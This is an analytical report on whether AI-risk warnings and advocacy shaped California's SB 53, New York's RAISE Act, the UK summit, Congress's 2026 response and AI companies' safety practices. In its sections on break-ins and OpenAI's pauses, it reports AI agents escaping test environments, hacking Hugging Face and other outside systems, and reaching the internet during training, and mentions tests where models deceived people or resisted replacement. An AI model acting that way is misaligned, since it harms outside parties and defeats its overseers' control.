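| Safety plan | Required before training | Developer writes and publishes its own | Developer writes and publishes its own |
| Outside audits | Required | Required from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer says whether it has it | No requirement |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
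| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, including contractors | Yes, for some employees |
| Plan for CalCompute | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CalCompute and the whistleblower protections are the parts of SB 53 most clearly inherited from earlier proposals. Both were in the version that senators considered in spring 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)*. The experts' final report came out in June, so neither provision can have come from it. CalCompute goes back to Wiener's 2023 outline.

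The duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents are harder to attribute, because Wiener added them in July, after the experts had reported. Encode AI (2025), one of the sponsors, said at the time that the amendments would write the experts' recommendations into law. But SB 1047 had already included published safety records and incident reports. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener gave a third source, saying SB 53 turned AI companies' voluntary commitments into law.

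All three probably contributed. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told legislators that the bill would formalise what the company and many of its competitors already did. This existing practice helps to explain why the bill met less resistance than SB 1047, but not why the state made the practices compulsory or why the bill included CalCompute.

The California Legislature's floor analysis *SB 53* (2025) lists Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. A hearing transcript published by CalMatters shows representatives of the first two testifying beside Wiener. Both groups had also sponsored SB 1047, along with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which is not listed for SB 53. The overlap is good evidence that the same campaign continued from one bill to the next.

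The opposition's influence, however, is the best documented. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, from September, states that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" and lists the changes. Legislators dropped the audits, even though the experts had emphasised independent evaluation, and cut the maximum penalty by 90%. No official paper explains as directly why the advocates got what they wanted. The trade groups still asked for more changes and cited the experts' report, which had advised against using developers' size to decide which ones to cover. SB 53 does this with its $500 million revenue threshold.

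The same September analysis mentions the extinction statement in a passage on loss of control, more than two years after the statement was published. Officials were therefore still using the warning as a reason to act long after journalists had stopped covering it. Other parts rely on newer evidence, including tests in which AI models deceived people or resisted replacement. That research could have persuaded legislators even if nobody had signed the statement.

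The evidence makes it very likely that the sponsors shaped SB 53 and that SB 1047 helped bring it about. The public warnings of 2023 plausibly helped start the process, but the records don't establish this. Wiener could have reached the same view at the salons or by using ChatGPT.

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. State officials must publish their first yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027. These summaries will give analysts some evidence about the enforcement step of the outcome ladder.

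### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. California's law therefore can't be the reason New York's legislators acted, though the 2024 debate over SB 1047 could have been.

The version New York's legislators passed was tougher than California's SB 53. According to the Californian committee's comparison, it would have given companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, against 15 days in California, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, but the 72-hour deadline stayed. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

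Hochul said the law built on California's framework. Her statement and the provisions the two laws share are strong evidence that California's SB 53 affected the final terms in New York. That influence made the New York law weaker. An analyst who credits advocates with the spread of California's model should also count what New York gave up to adopt it.

### The British summit of 2023

The British government's decision to hold an AI safety summit is harder to trace to advocacy because it needed no vote. In California, most of the evidence comes from sponsor lists, committee papers and successive versions of a bill. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, could call a summit without producing any of these records.

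The dates suggest that something changed the Sunak government's approach in the spring of 2023. In a policy paper in late March, the government promised light regulation and said little about catastrophe. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official statement afterwards mentioned existential threats. The statement on extinction risk from AI came out on 30 May, and Sunak said publicly in response that the government was looking at the issue very carefully. He announced the AI safety summit about a week later.

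The extinction statement can't have introduced Downing Street to the idea, since officials had used the word "existential" six days earlier. The idea could have come from the pause letter, or from the three executives who spoke to Sunak in private and also signed the extinction statement. Sunak may also have wanted Britain to lead on an issue where no other country had yet taken charge. These explanations could all be true, and we can't tell from the public timeline how much each contributed.

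Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech in October, a few days before the summit. Evaluators for the World Bank guide treated a similar official speech, in which a head of state cited the Bank's analysis, as strong evidence. Sunak's speech is weaker evidence because he had announced the summit more than four months earlier. He may have been looking to justify a decision he had already made.

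Laurie Clarke of Politico investigated how advocacy reached Downing Street in *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, which Thorstad cites as his source on the summit. Clarke published it in September 2023, about seven weeks before the summit, when the government's internal papers were not public. The advice Sunak received before he announced the summit would settle the matter, but British governments normally release such files after about 20 years, so historians may have to wait until the 2040s.

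The summit produced a declaration by 28 countries and the European Union that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but no binding law followed in Britain. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised one for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the party has not passed it despite winning a large majority. Opponents have far fewer chances to block a bill from a British majority government than a bill in Congress. The lack of a law is therefore stronger evidence that the government had other priorities in Britain than it would be in the United States.

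### Claimed credit and missing records

People who took part in a campaign are often the only witnesses to what happened, and most have a reason to exaggerate or play down their role. When Newsom signed SB 53, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) described the law as the conclusion of a campaign the group had led with Senator Wiener and the other sponsors. Wiener, in a statement published by the Governor of California (2025), thanked Newsom for convening the experts and helping to refine the bill. Both accounts may be true, but the group has donors to impress and Wiener needs the governor's signature on future bills, so they would probably have said much the same if their accounts were only half true.

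Such testimony should therefore change an analyst's estimate only a little. Suppose the matching text in the earlier example has raised the probability of influence to 77%. A campaigner then says in an interview that the campaign made the difference. If campaigners say this 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it isn't, the probability rises to 84%. Interviewing a colleague from the same office may add nothing, because the two have probably told each other the story many times.

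Private meetings pose a different problem, because a lack of evidence may mean only that nobody took notes. One way around this is to compare dated drafts. In a case described in the World Bank guide, evaluators wanted to know whether the Bank's ideas had influenced a country's reforms, but they couldn't interview the national officials involved. At first, a local think tank seemed to have had more influence than the Bank. The evaluators then found that many of the think tank's ideas had appeared in the Bank's early drafts but not in the think tank's own earlier work. A researcher could make the same comparison for SB 1047 if Wiener's office and the sponsors released their drafts.

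The analyst may be biased too. Befani warns that evaluators tend to study the organisation they were hired to evaluate more thoroughly than its rivals, and to overlook documents that could explain the same result. They also prefer looking for smoking guns to setting hoop tests that their theory might fail. An evaluator who interviewed only the sponsors of SB 53 would probably conclude that the sponsors were decisive. A fairer evaluator would list the expected evidence in advance, include some that would count against the sponsors, and spend as much time on the trade associations, the unions and the governor's staff as on the sponsors.

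Properly tracing a law back to advocacy takes a lot of work. *Methodologies for measuring influence* (Tsui and Lucas, 2013) describes an evaluation of a campaign to influence one US Supreme Court decision, for which the team reviewed hundreds of documents and interviewed 45 people. It also notes that the choice of starting point is often contentious. An analyst could begin the Californian story with the Asilomar conference in 2017, ChatGPT in November 2022 or the pause letter in March 2023, and each choice would make a different event look like the origin.

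## Did the September 2026 warnings move Washington?

Members of Congress reacted to the September 2026 warnings within days, and the warnings probably helped some proposals. But many proposals were older than the warnings, and Congress had passed none of them by early December. AI break-ins, government controls on new models and a Democratic election victory could each explain much of what changed.

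### The order of events

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as intended, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Other researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI also supported Coxon, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). So did Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Coxon left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, which made his warning harder to dismiss as advertising for the company.

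By Friday, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Solender reported that Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. On Saturday Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry had to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

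On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws.

A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). In the one-page document, the companies promised outside evaluation and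 oversight by their boards.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). By 4 December, legislators had put forward three substantial bills on the most advanced AI, and the White House had announced the first deadlines under the Accord.

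### What had already begun

Members of Congress introduced about 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, or about three every two weeks, so a few new ones in late September would have been normal even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic. Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that by 14 September there were already dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow.

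| Item | Before 8 September | Afterwards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Draft in June, bill on 23 July | Its Democratic sponsor rewrote it | Begun before |
| House kill-switch bill | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had introduced it | Lieu promoted it | Begun before |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill on testing AI | Introduced in 2025 | Its sponsors pressed for a vote | Begun before, perhaps sped up |
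| Bipartisan Senate safety bill | Senators were almost certainly negotiating | Nearly ready by 10 September | Begun before |
| Senate kill-switch bill | The House version existed | John Kennedy announced one | New bill, old idea |
| Ban on superintelligence | Campaigners had called for one since October 2025 | Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill | Probably sped up |
| White House Accord | No known work | Mark Zuckerberg proposed it in late September | New |
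| SAFE AI and MONITOR bills | No public text | Sponsors released texts around the start of December | New |
| House AI safety caucus | Did not exist | Members announced it after the election | New |

The warnings can't have caused bills that were introduced before them, though they may have sped those bills up. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, wrote that the warnings had revived existing proposals, but the article's examples mostly show sponsors promoting their bills harder rather than the bills advancing. The eleven AI bills that Saxena counted as clearing committee over the summer were still waiting for a floor vote on 17 September, with the House about to leave for six weeks.

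Congress was already moving unusually fast when Coxon resigned. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took only seven weeks to turn the core of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act, with four more sponsors from both parties. A comparison of the months before and after 8 September should use that pace as its baseline, because comparing the autumn of 2026 with 2024 would credit the warnings with a change that had already happened.

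The timing of the bipartisan Senate bill is misleading. On 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Senators from two parties rarely agree on a bill that quickly, so they must have begun before the post, although the post may have affected when they planned to act.

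The warnings had more influence on the proposed ban on superintelligence. Sanders promised the bill within three days of the resignation and unveiled it two weeks later. The idea wasn't new, and he had called for a halt to new data centres in December 2025, but the warnings probably led him to introduce the bill sooner. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill's supporters also wanted to influence the next presidential race. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said. The bill could do that even if Congress never votes on it.

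### How the White House Accord began

The Accord began after the warnings, so the warnings could have caused it. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that the conversation was with Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with Trump. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

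The first reports of the Accord gave other reasons for it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presented it as Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) said that the White House meeting was aimed at Americans' fears about AI, and that some of the executives there had called for a slowdown after AI agents went rogue. Neither article mentions Coxon. The warnings could still have contributed, since they added to the public's fears and came just before the executives' calls for a slowdown.

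Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from those calls. One plausible explanation is that the warnings made a slowdown seem possible, and executives who didn't want one looked for something milder. If so, the warnings helped produce a policy that partly helped prevent what the people issuing them wanted. But Zuckerberg described the Accord to reporters as "a start", and Meta declined to comment on how it came about, so his motive remains a guess.

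The text gave the government little power. Stan noted that it set no penalties or timetable, and that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Trump called the text "morally binding". Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" the technology. His adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the document only a start.

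In December the administration added deadlines. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January. The promises are still voluntary, but anyone can check whether the companies keep the first two.

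Like Britain's AI Security Institute, the Accord could become a substitute for a law. If Republican leaders and the White House often cite it against a safety bill in 2027, and undecided legislators accept the argument, one effect of the warnings may have been to weaken the case for legislation.

During Xi's visit, the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The agreement came two weeks after Coxon's resignation, but diplomats usually negotiate such agreements well before a visit. Trump played down the agreement and asked why he would want to cooperate when America was ahead.

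### Break-ins, recess and controls on models

The most serious rival explanation for Congress's reaction is the series of AI break-ins disclosed that summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases, disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents.

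Some legislators said they were acting because of the break-ins. In the letter asking for a vote on their bill, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote that hacking by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. The passages Solender quoted don't mention the insiders. ARI and its partners cited both the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts.

Dozens of members of Congress spoke up in the three days after Coxon's post. If the break-ins had been enough to prompt them, they should have reacted strongly in late July and August, so the timing seems to favour the warnings. But Congress is normally away in August, and Coxon posted the day after Labor Day, when members usually return to Washington. Some of the September surge may have come from members returning to work.

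Social media posts could help separate these explanations, because members keep posting during a recess. An analyst could count members' posts about AI catastrophe each day from early July and note whether each one mentions a break-in, an insider or both. A steady rise through August would suggest that the break-ins were already alarming members. A jump on 8 and 9 September, with most of the new posts mentioning Coxon or Hubinger, would suggest that the warnings had more influence.

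The break-ins and the warnings probably also strengthened each other. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, suggested that Coxon's post spread further than earlier warnings partly because the Hugging Face hack had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong. Without the hack, his post might have attracted no more attention than earlier resignations. Legislators, in turn, might have treated the hack as an ordinary cybersecurity problem if insiders hadn't been saying that AI could kill everyone.

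The Trump administration had started to intervene before the first break-ins became public. Bullock noted that its attitude had shifted in April, after Anthropic announced Mythos. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that Trump had signed an executive order on AI. The order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release.

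On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Because Washington had already acted to control which models companies release, the September warnings at most encouraged legislators to write such controls into law.

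Legislators also had to divide their time among other worries about AI. In the week after Coxon's resignation, Johnson planned to bring a bill on data centres to the House floor, but none on catastrophic risk. Electricity prices and local opposition to data centres explain that choice better than fear of extinction does. As Forlini suggested, worries about jobs may also have made voters and legislators more willing to listen to Coxon, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of those worries from that of the warnings.

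### The leaders who did not act

Johnson's inaction counts against any claim that the warnings transformed the federal agenda. On 13 September he said that Congress should not "smother" innovation, and he signalled that the House would take no action on AI before the election. Trump wrote the next day that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". Members of both parties told the Associated Press that no AI legislation would advance. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other unfinished business, including the budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

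This is only moderate evidence against an effect, because the House had just four working days left before the election when Solender wrote on 11 September. Even persuasive warnings could hardly have produced a law in that time. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". The warnings did not alarm the leaders who control the floor enough to change the timetable, so the resignation was evidently not such a moment for them.

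The message also put off the most senior Democrat on one House committee, who told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. This view is probably sincere, because an anonymous politician has less reason to perform for voters, but it comes from one person. The same legislator supported a select committee on AI, because its members could learn the subject and save other committees the work. A new institution may therefore win votes from people who reject the warning that prompted it.

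Constantin reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". This hostility is only weak evidence that the warnings backfired, because the administration had already opposed most AI regulation throughout 2025. Trump called the danger a hoax in mid-September but welcomed the Accord two weeks later, so his earlier words are a poor guide to the warnings' net effect on him.

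Coxon also gave officials little to adopt. Forlini complained that Coxon proposed no legislation and offered no documents or specific examples of negligence that regulators could use. Hawley, Blumenthal, Obernolte and Trahan did have proposals ready, so Congress's options for responding to the warnings were bills written for other reasons.

### Campaign money and the midterms

Both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the midterms, and most of that effort began before September. In early 2026 Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety. By spring Leading the Future, the main group on the industry's side, had raised more than $50 million, according to Transformer. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, described tens of millions of dollars of spending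 in June. Little of this money can be a reaction to Coxon.

The industry spent less than its opponents. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counted $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Industry groups spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour AI safety or take a populist line on AI spent $44.4 million. The figures run to 6 November and were due for an update in December.

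Leading the Future seems to have held money back. Gage lists $75 million from its largest donors, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. That is far more than the $27.9 million the whole industry side spent directly on races, although a super PAC also has other costs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. Data centres added to that backlash, and the September warnings may have too.

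The industry's groups did badly. Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, and *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) calls that the only competitive race it took part in. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. The rival group Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. It would be unwise to rely on that description, because Public First was on the other side and many Republicans lost on election night regardless of who funded them.

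The same caution applies to the populist groups' record. Gage reports that two of these groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. If each candidate had an 80% chance of losing without any AI money, and the races were independent, there would be a 9% chance that all 11 would lose. If each had a 90% chance of losing, that would rise to 31%. A national swing against one party makes a clean sweep even more likely, and campaign groups prefer to target candidates they expect to beat.

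The AI questions that voters decided directly were about data centres, and 40 of 41 local ballot measures went against the industry. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim judged that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, because voters who worried about AI might have voted the same way anyway. The poll question also combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking about extinction.

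The election therefore looks like a largely separate cause of any law that follows. Democrats would very probably have won without Coxon. But several Democrats had told Solender in September that they would tackle AI in 2027 if they won, so the warnings may have helped decide how the party would use its majority. Hashim also expects legislators to fear the industry's money less after its defeats, which could matter even if the money never had much influence on voters.

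A Democratic majority is not enough to pass a law. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the party might have 56 senators, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. Trump would also have to sign the bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the House and, if all 100 senators voted, 67 senators, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators instead of four.

### What the December bills contain

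A month after the election, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table sets the bills beside the demands that ARI and its partners made in September.

| Demand of 16 September | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
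|---|---|---|---|
| Binding government standards | Yes | Companies need approval before release | No |
| Independent evaluation | Government evaluators work inside companies | Independent organisations test models | Independent organisations test models |
| No override of stronger state laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The overlap is considerable, but much of it predates the coalition's letter and can't be credited to it. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* shows that the FRONTIER Act already included independent audits in July. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as effectively formalising the Trump administration's existing approach to new models.

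All three bills leave stronger state laws in place, unlike the June draft, which would have overridden them. The election is probably the main reason. Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the draft with Trahan, has not formally joined the new version, and Democrats who expect a large majority have less need to make concessions to Republicans. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte in December, so some of the override could return.

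The part of the SAFE AI Act closest to Coxon's complaint that companies were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" concerns AI systems that improve themselves. The draft would let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to address self-improvement directly. The sponsors may have taken the idea from the insiders, from the company heads who asked for a slowdown, or from researchers who had worried about self-improvement for decades. The sponsors' correspondence and early drafts would show which.

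These bills are limited evidence of Congress's intentions because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed expires then. Sponsors who publish a text in December are mostly preparing for the next Congress, where they will have to introduce it again. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, and it has just one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

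Legislators are also preparing new institutions. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described plans for the first congressional caucus devoted to the safety risks of advanced AI. Its founders are two Democrats and Moran, the Republican who co-wrote the kill-switch bill. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. A caucus has no power over bills, so joining one commits members to little. A joint committee with staff and a budget would be much better evidence that catastrophic risk had reached the agenda.

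At congressional hearings in December, members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China. Counting these as AI hearings would show a surge in official attention that had nothing to do with extinction.

### A verdict for each step

The evidence that the warnings had an effect gets weaker further up the outcome ladder.

| Step | What had happened by early December | Did the warnings contribute? | What could change the verdict |
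|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Dozens of members called for action within three days | Very probably | Counts showing that members' alarm was rising just as fast in August |
| Agenda | House leaders gave catastrophic risk no floor time before the election; members then formed a caucus | Little before the election, plausibly since | A funded committee or a floor vote early in 2027 |
| Proposal | Legislators released a superintelligence ban and three frontier AI bills | Probably to the ban's timing, plausibly to the rest | Drafts dated before 8 September |
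| Adoption | Congress passed no safety law; companies signed the Accord | Possibly to the Accord | Accounts by Johnson, Huang or White House staff of why they wanted it |
| Enforcement | No penalties under the Accord | No sign so far | What officials do if a company misses a deadline |

A federal safety law in 2027 would not prove that the warnings helped. Suppose a Democratic Congress had a 30% chance of enacting one that year if the warnings made no difference, and a 40% chance if they helped. An analyst who was 50% confident that they helped would be 57% confident after a law passed, and 46% confident if none did. The sponsors' drafts and letters from August and September 2026 would be more informative than the vote, because they could show what legislators planned before Coxon resigned.

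## How would we know whether warnings changed what AI companies do?

Companies can respond to a warning faster than Congress can, but they leave fewer public records of their reasons. An analyst first has to judge whether a company really changed its conduct, then whether the warnings caused the change. So far, the costliest steps by AI companies have followed accidents more closely than warnings.

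### How activists influence firms without a law

According to King (2011), researchers mostly explain the influence of protests and boycotts by how much they disrupt a target's resources and routines. In 1960, Black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a Woolworth's lunch counter that served only white people. A manager reported that the sit-ins had cost the store about $200,000 and halved its profits for the year, and the store gave in.

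Most protests cost a company much less than that. In 2007 Brayden King and Sarah Soule published a study of whether protests hurt companies through their share prices instead. They examined 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990 that *The New York Times* had covered. They used how each company's share price normally moved with the market to predict its return around the protest, then compared that prediction with the actual return. If a share would normally have risen 2% and rose only 1%, the difference, called the abnormal return, was −1%.

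Over 26 trading days, from 20 before the protest to 5 after it, the abnormal return averaged −1.03%, or about $100 million for a company worth $10 billion. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the *Times* was associated with a further fall of 0.1 percentage points. Prices fell about 4 percentage points further when the protest was about workers, and about 5.5 points further when it was about consumers. Neither the size of the protest nor a boycott made a detectable difference. King told BYU News that a protester's best weapon is "the media giving the story a lot of space".

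These figures probably overstate the effect of protest. When King and Soule left out protests that coincided with other major news about the company, such as layoffs or lawsuits, the average fall shrank to 0.40%. Most of the 26 days also came before the protest, so the same bad news could have upset both investors and protesters. The result for boycotts is weak because only about 7% of the protests involved one.

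Companies that had already received a lot of coverage lost less, perhaps because investors knew about their problems. That suggests a warning would have less effect on the share price of a famous AI company. It might even raise the price, if investors take "this technology could kill everyone" as a sign that the product is powerful.

Share prices are only one way that warnings could affect AI companies:

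- Reputation. Businesses and governments may avoid a supplier that looks reckless. Lost contracts would be a sign of this.
- Employees. Laboratories compete for a small number of researchers, who can resign or refuse offers. An analyst would look for departures, internal petitions and changes in recruitment.
- Investors. They can demand safeguards or withhold money, and some of this would show up in shareholder resolutions and funding terms.
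- Fear of regulation. A company may adopt a rule voluntarily to avoid a stricter one. If so, its safety steps should come when a law looks likely and stop when the danger passes.

### A test for safety steps

Five questions help to separate real responses from publicity and coincidence.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What did the step cost? | A company can take a free step without being persuaded of anything |
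| Had the company already planned it? | The warning cannot have caused a decision that came before it |
| Does it match a public demand? | A close match with an unusual demand suggests that the company was listening |
| Can the company quietly undo it? | A promise that managers can drop unnoticed does little to restrain them |
| Did the company keep to it? | Many promises get more publicity than their abandonment |

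The last question often takes a year or more to answer. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team that would study how to control AI much smarter than people. An analyst writing that August would have counted the promise as a major change, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

Giving up a lot to make a change shows that a company was serious, but not why. To attribute the change to warnings, an analyst also needs evidence about timing and motive.

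### After the pause letter

The letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading laboratory announced a pause in response. In May Google said it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Kayser-Bril (2026) points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that some of the executives who signed the letter ran AI businesses themselves, and that none of them kept to it. Elon Musk, the best known of them, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

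Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. This matched what the letter asked for, so a campaigner could have claimed it as partial compliance. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, and Altman did not say that it had cancelled or postponed anything, so the company seems to have given up nothing by making the statement.

The lack of a pause is weak evidence of whether the letter changed anyone's mind, because any laboratory that stopped alone would have fallen behind its competitors. Managers who agreed with the letter but expected their rivals to ignore it would have carried on, just like managers who thought it was nonsense.

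### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that followed the British one, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In a safety framework, a company states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in September and December 2023, before the Seoul commitments, so the commitments can't have caused them. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs within about a week of each other in February 2025, just before the deadline, so the commitments probably did influence them. Public warnings could have influenced these three companies through the summits only if they had helped bring the summits about.

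People disagree about how much a framework restrains the company that wrote it. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 version by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They concluded that the framework requests tests for a few dangers and demands no tests. The chief executive appoints OpenAI's internal safety advisers, can reject their recommendations and can decide without them. A board committee oversees these decisions, but the chief executive co-led it when the study was written.

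Part of this criticism depends on a very strict standard. Coggins and colleagues compared the framework with 24 categories of risk, including discrimination and job losses, though OpenAI wrote it for severe harms such as biological weapons. They also noted that the framework is only a PDF file, which is true of most voluntary policies. Their point about the chief executive is harder to answer, because it means one person can set the safeguards aside.

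Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes the companies' policies more favourably than Coggins and colleagues do. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind firmly commit them to halt work or withhold a model if the required safeguards are missing, and they name who decides. But Mengesha notes that Anthropic can lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without them, and Coggins and colleagues found a similar exception for competition at OpenAI. The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because Mengesha mainly describes what the companies promised, while Coggins and colleagues ask who could stop a company from breaking its promise.

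The frameworks have had some practical effect. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattack skills, which required stronger safeguards. But two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Even if the new version is stricter, limits do not firmly bind a company that can rewrite them as its models get close to them.

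Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. This makes it harder for a company to weaken its commitments quietly, but publishing a framework is no longer a voluntary response to warnings. OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. OpenAI says its original framework sometimes goes beyond those requirements, and only those extra commitments are still voluntary.

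### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training some of its models. Much of the training it halted was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| When | Two weeks, from late July | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI's reasons | Its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Astra showed signs of dangerous cyberattack skills | An agent had reached the internet during training |
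| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models |
| When OpenAI announced it | 18 August, after the pause had ended | 25 September, during the pause |

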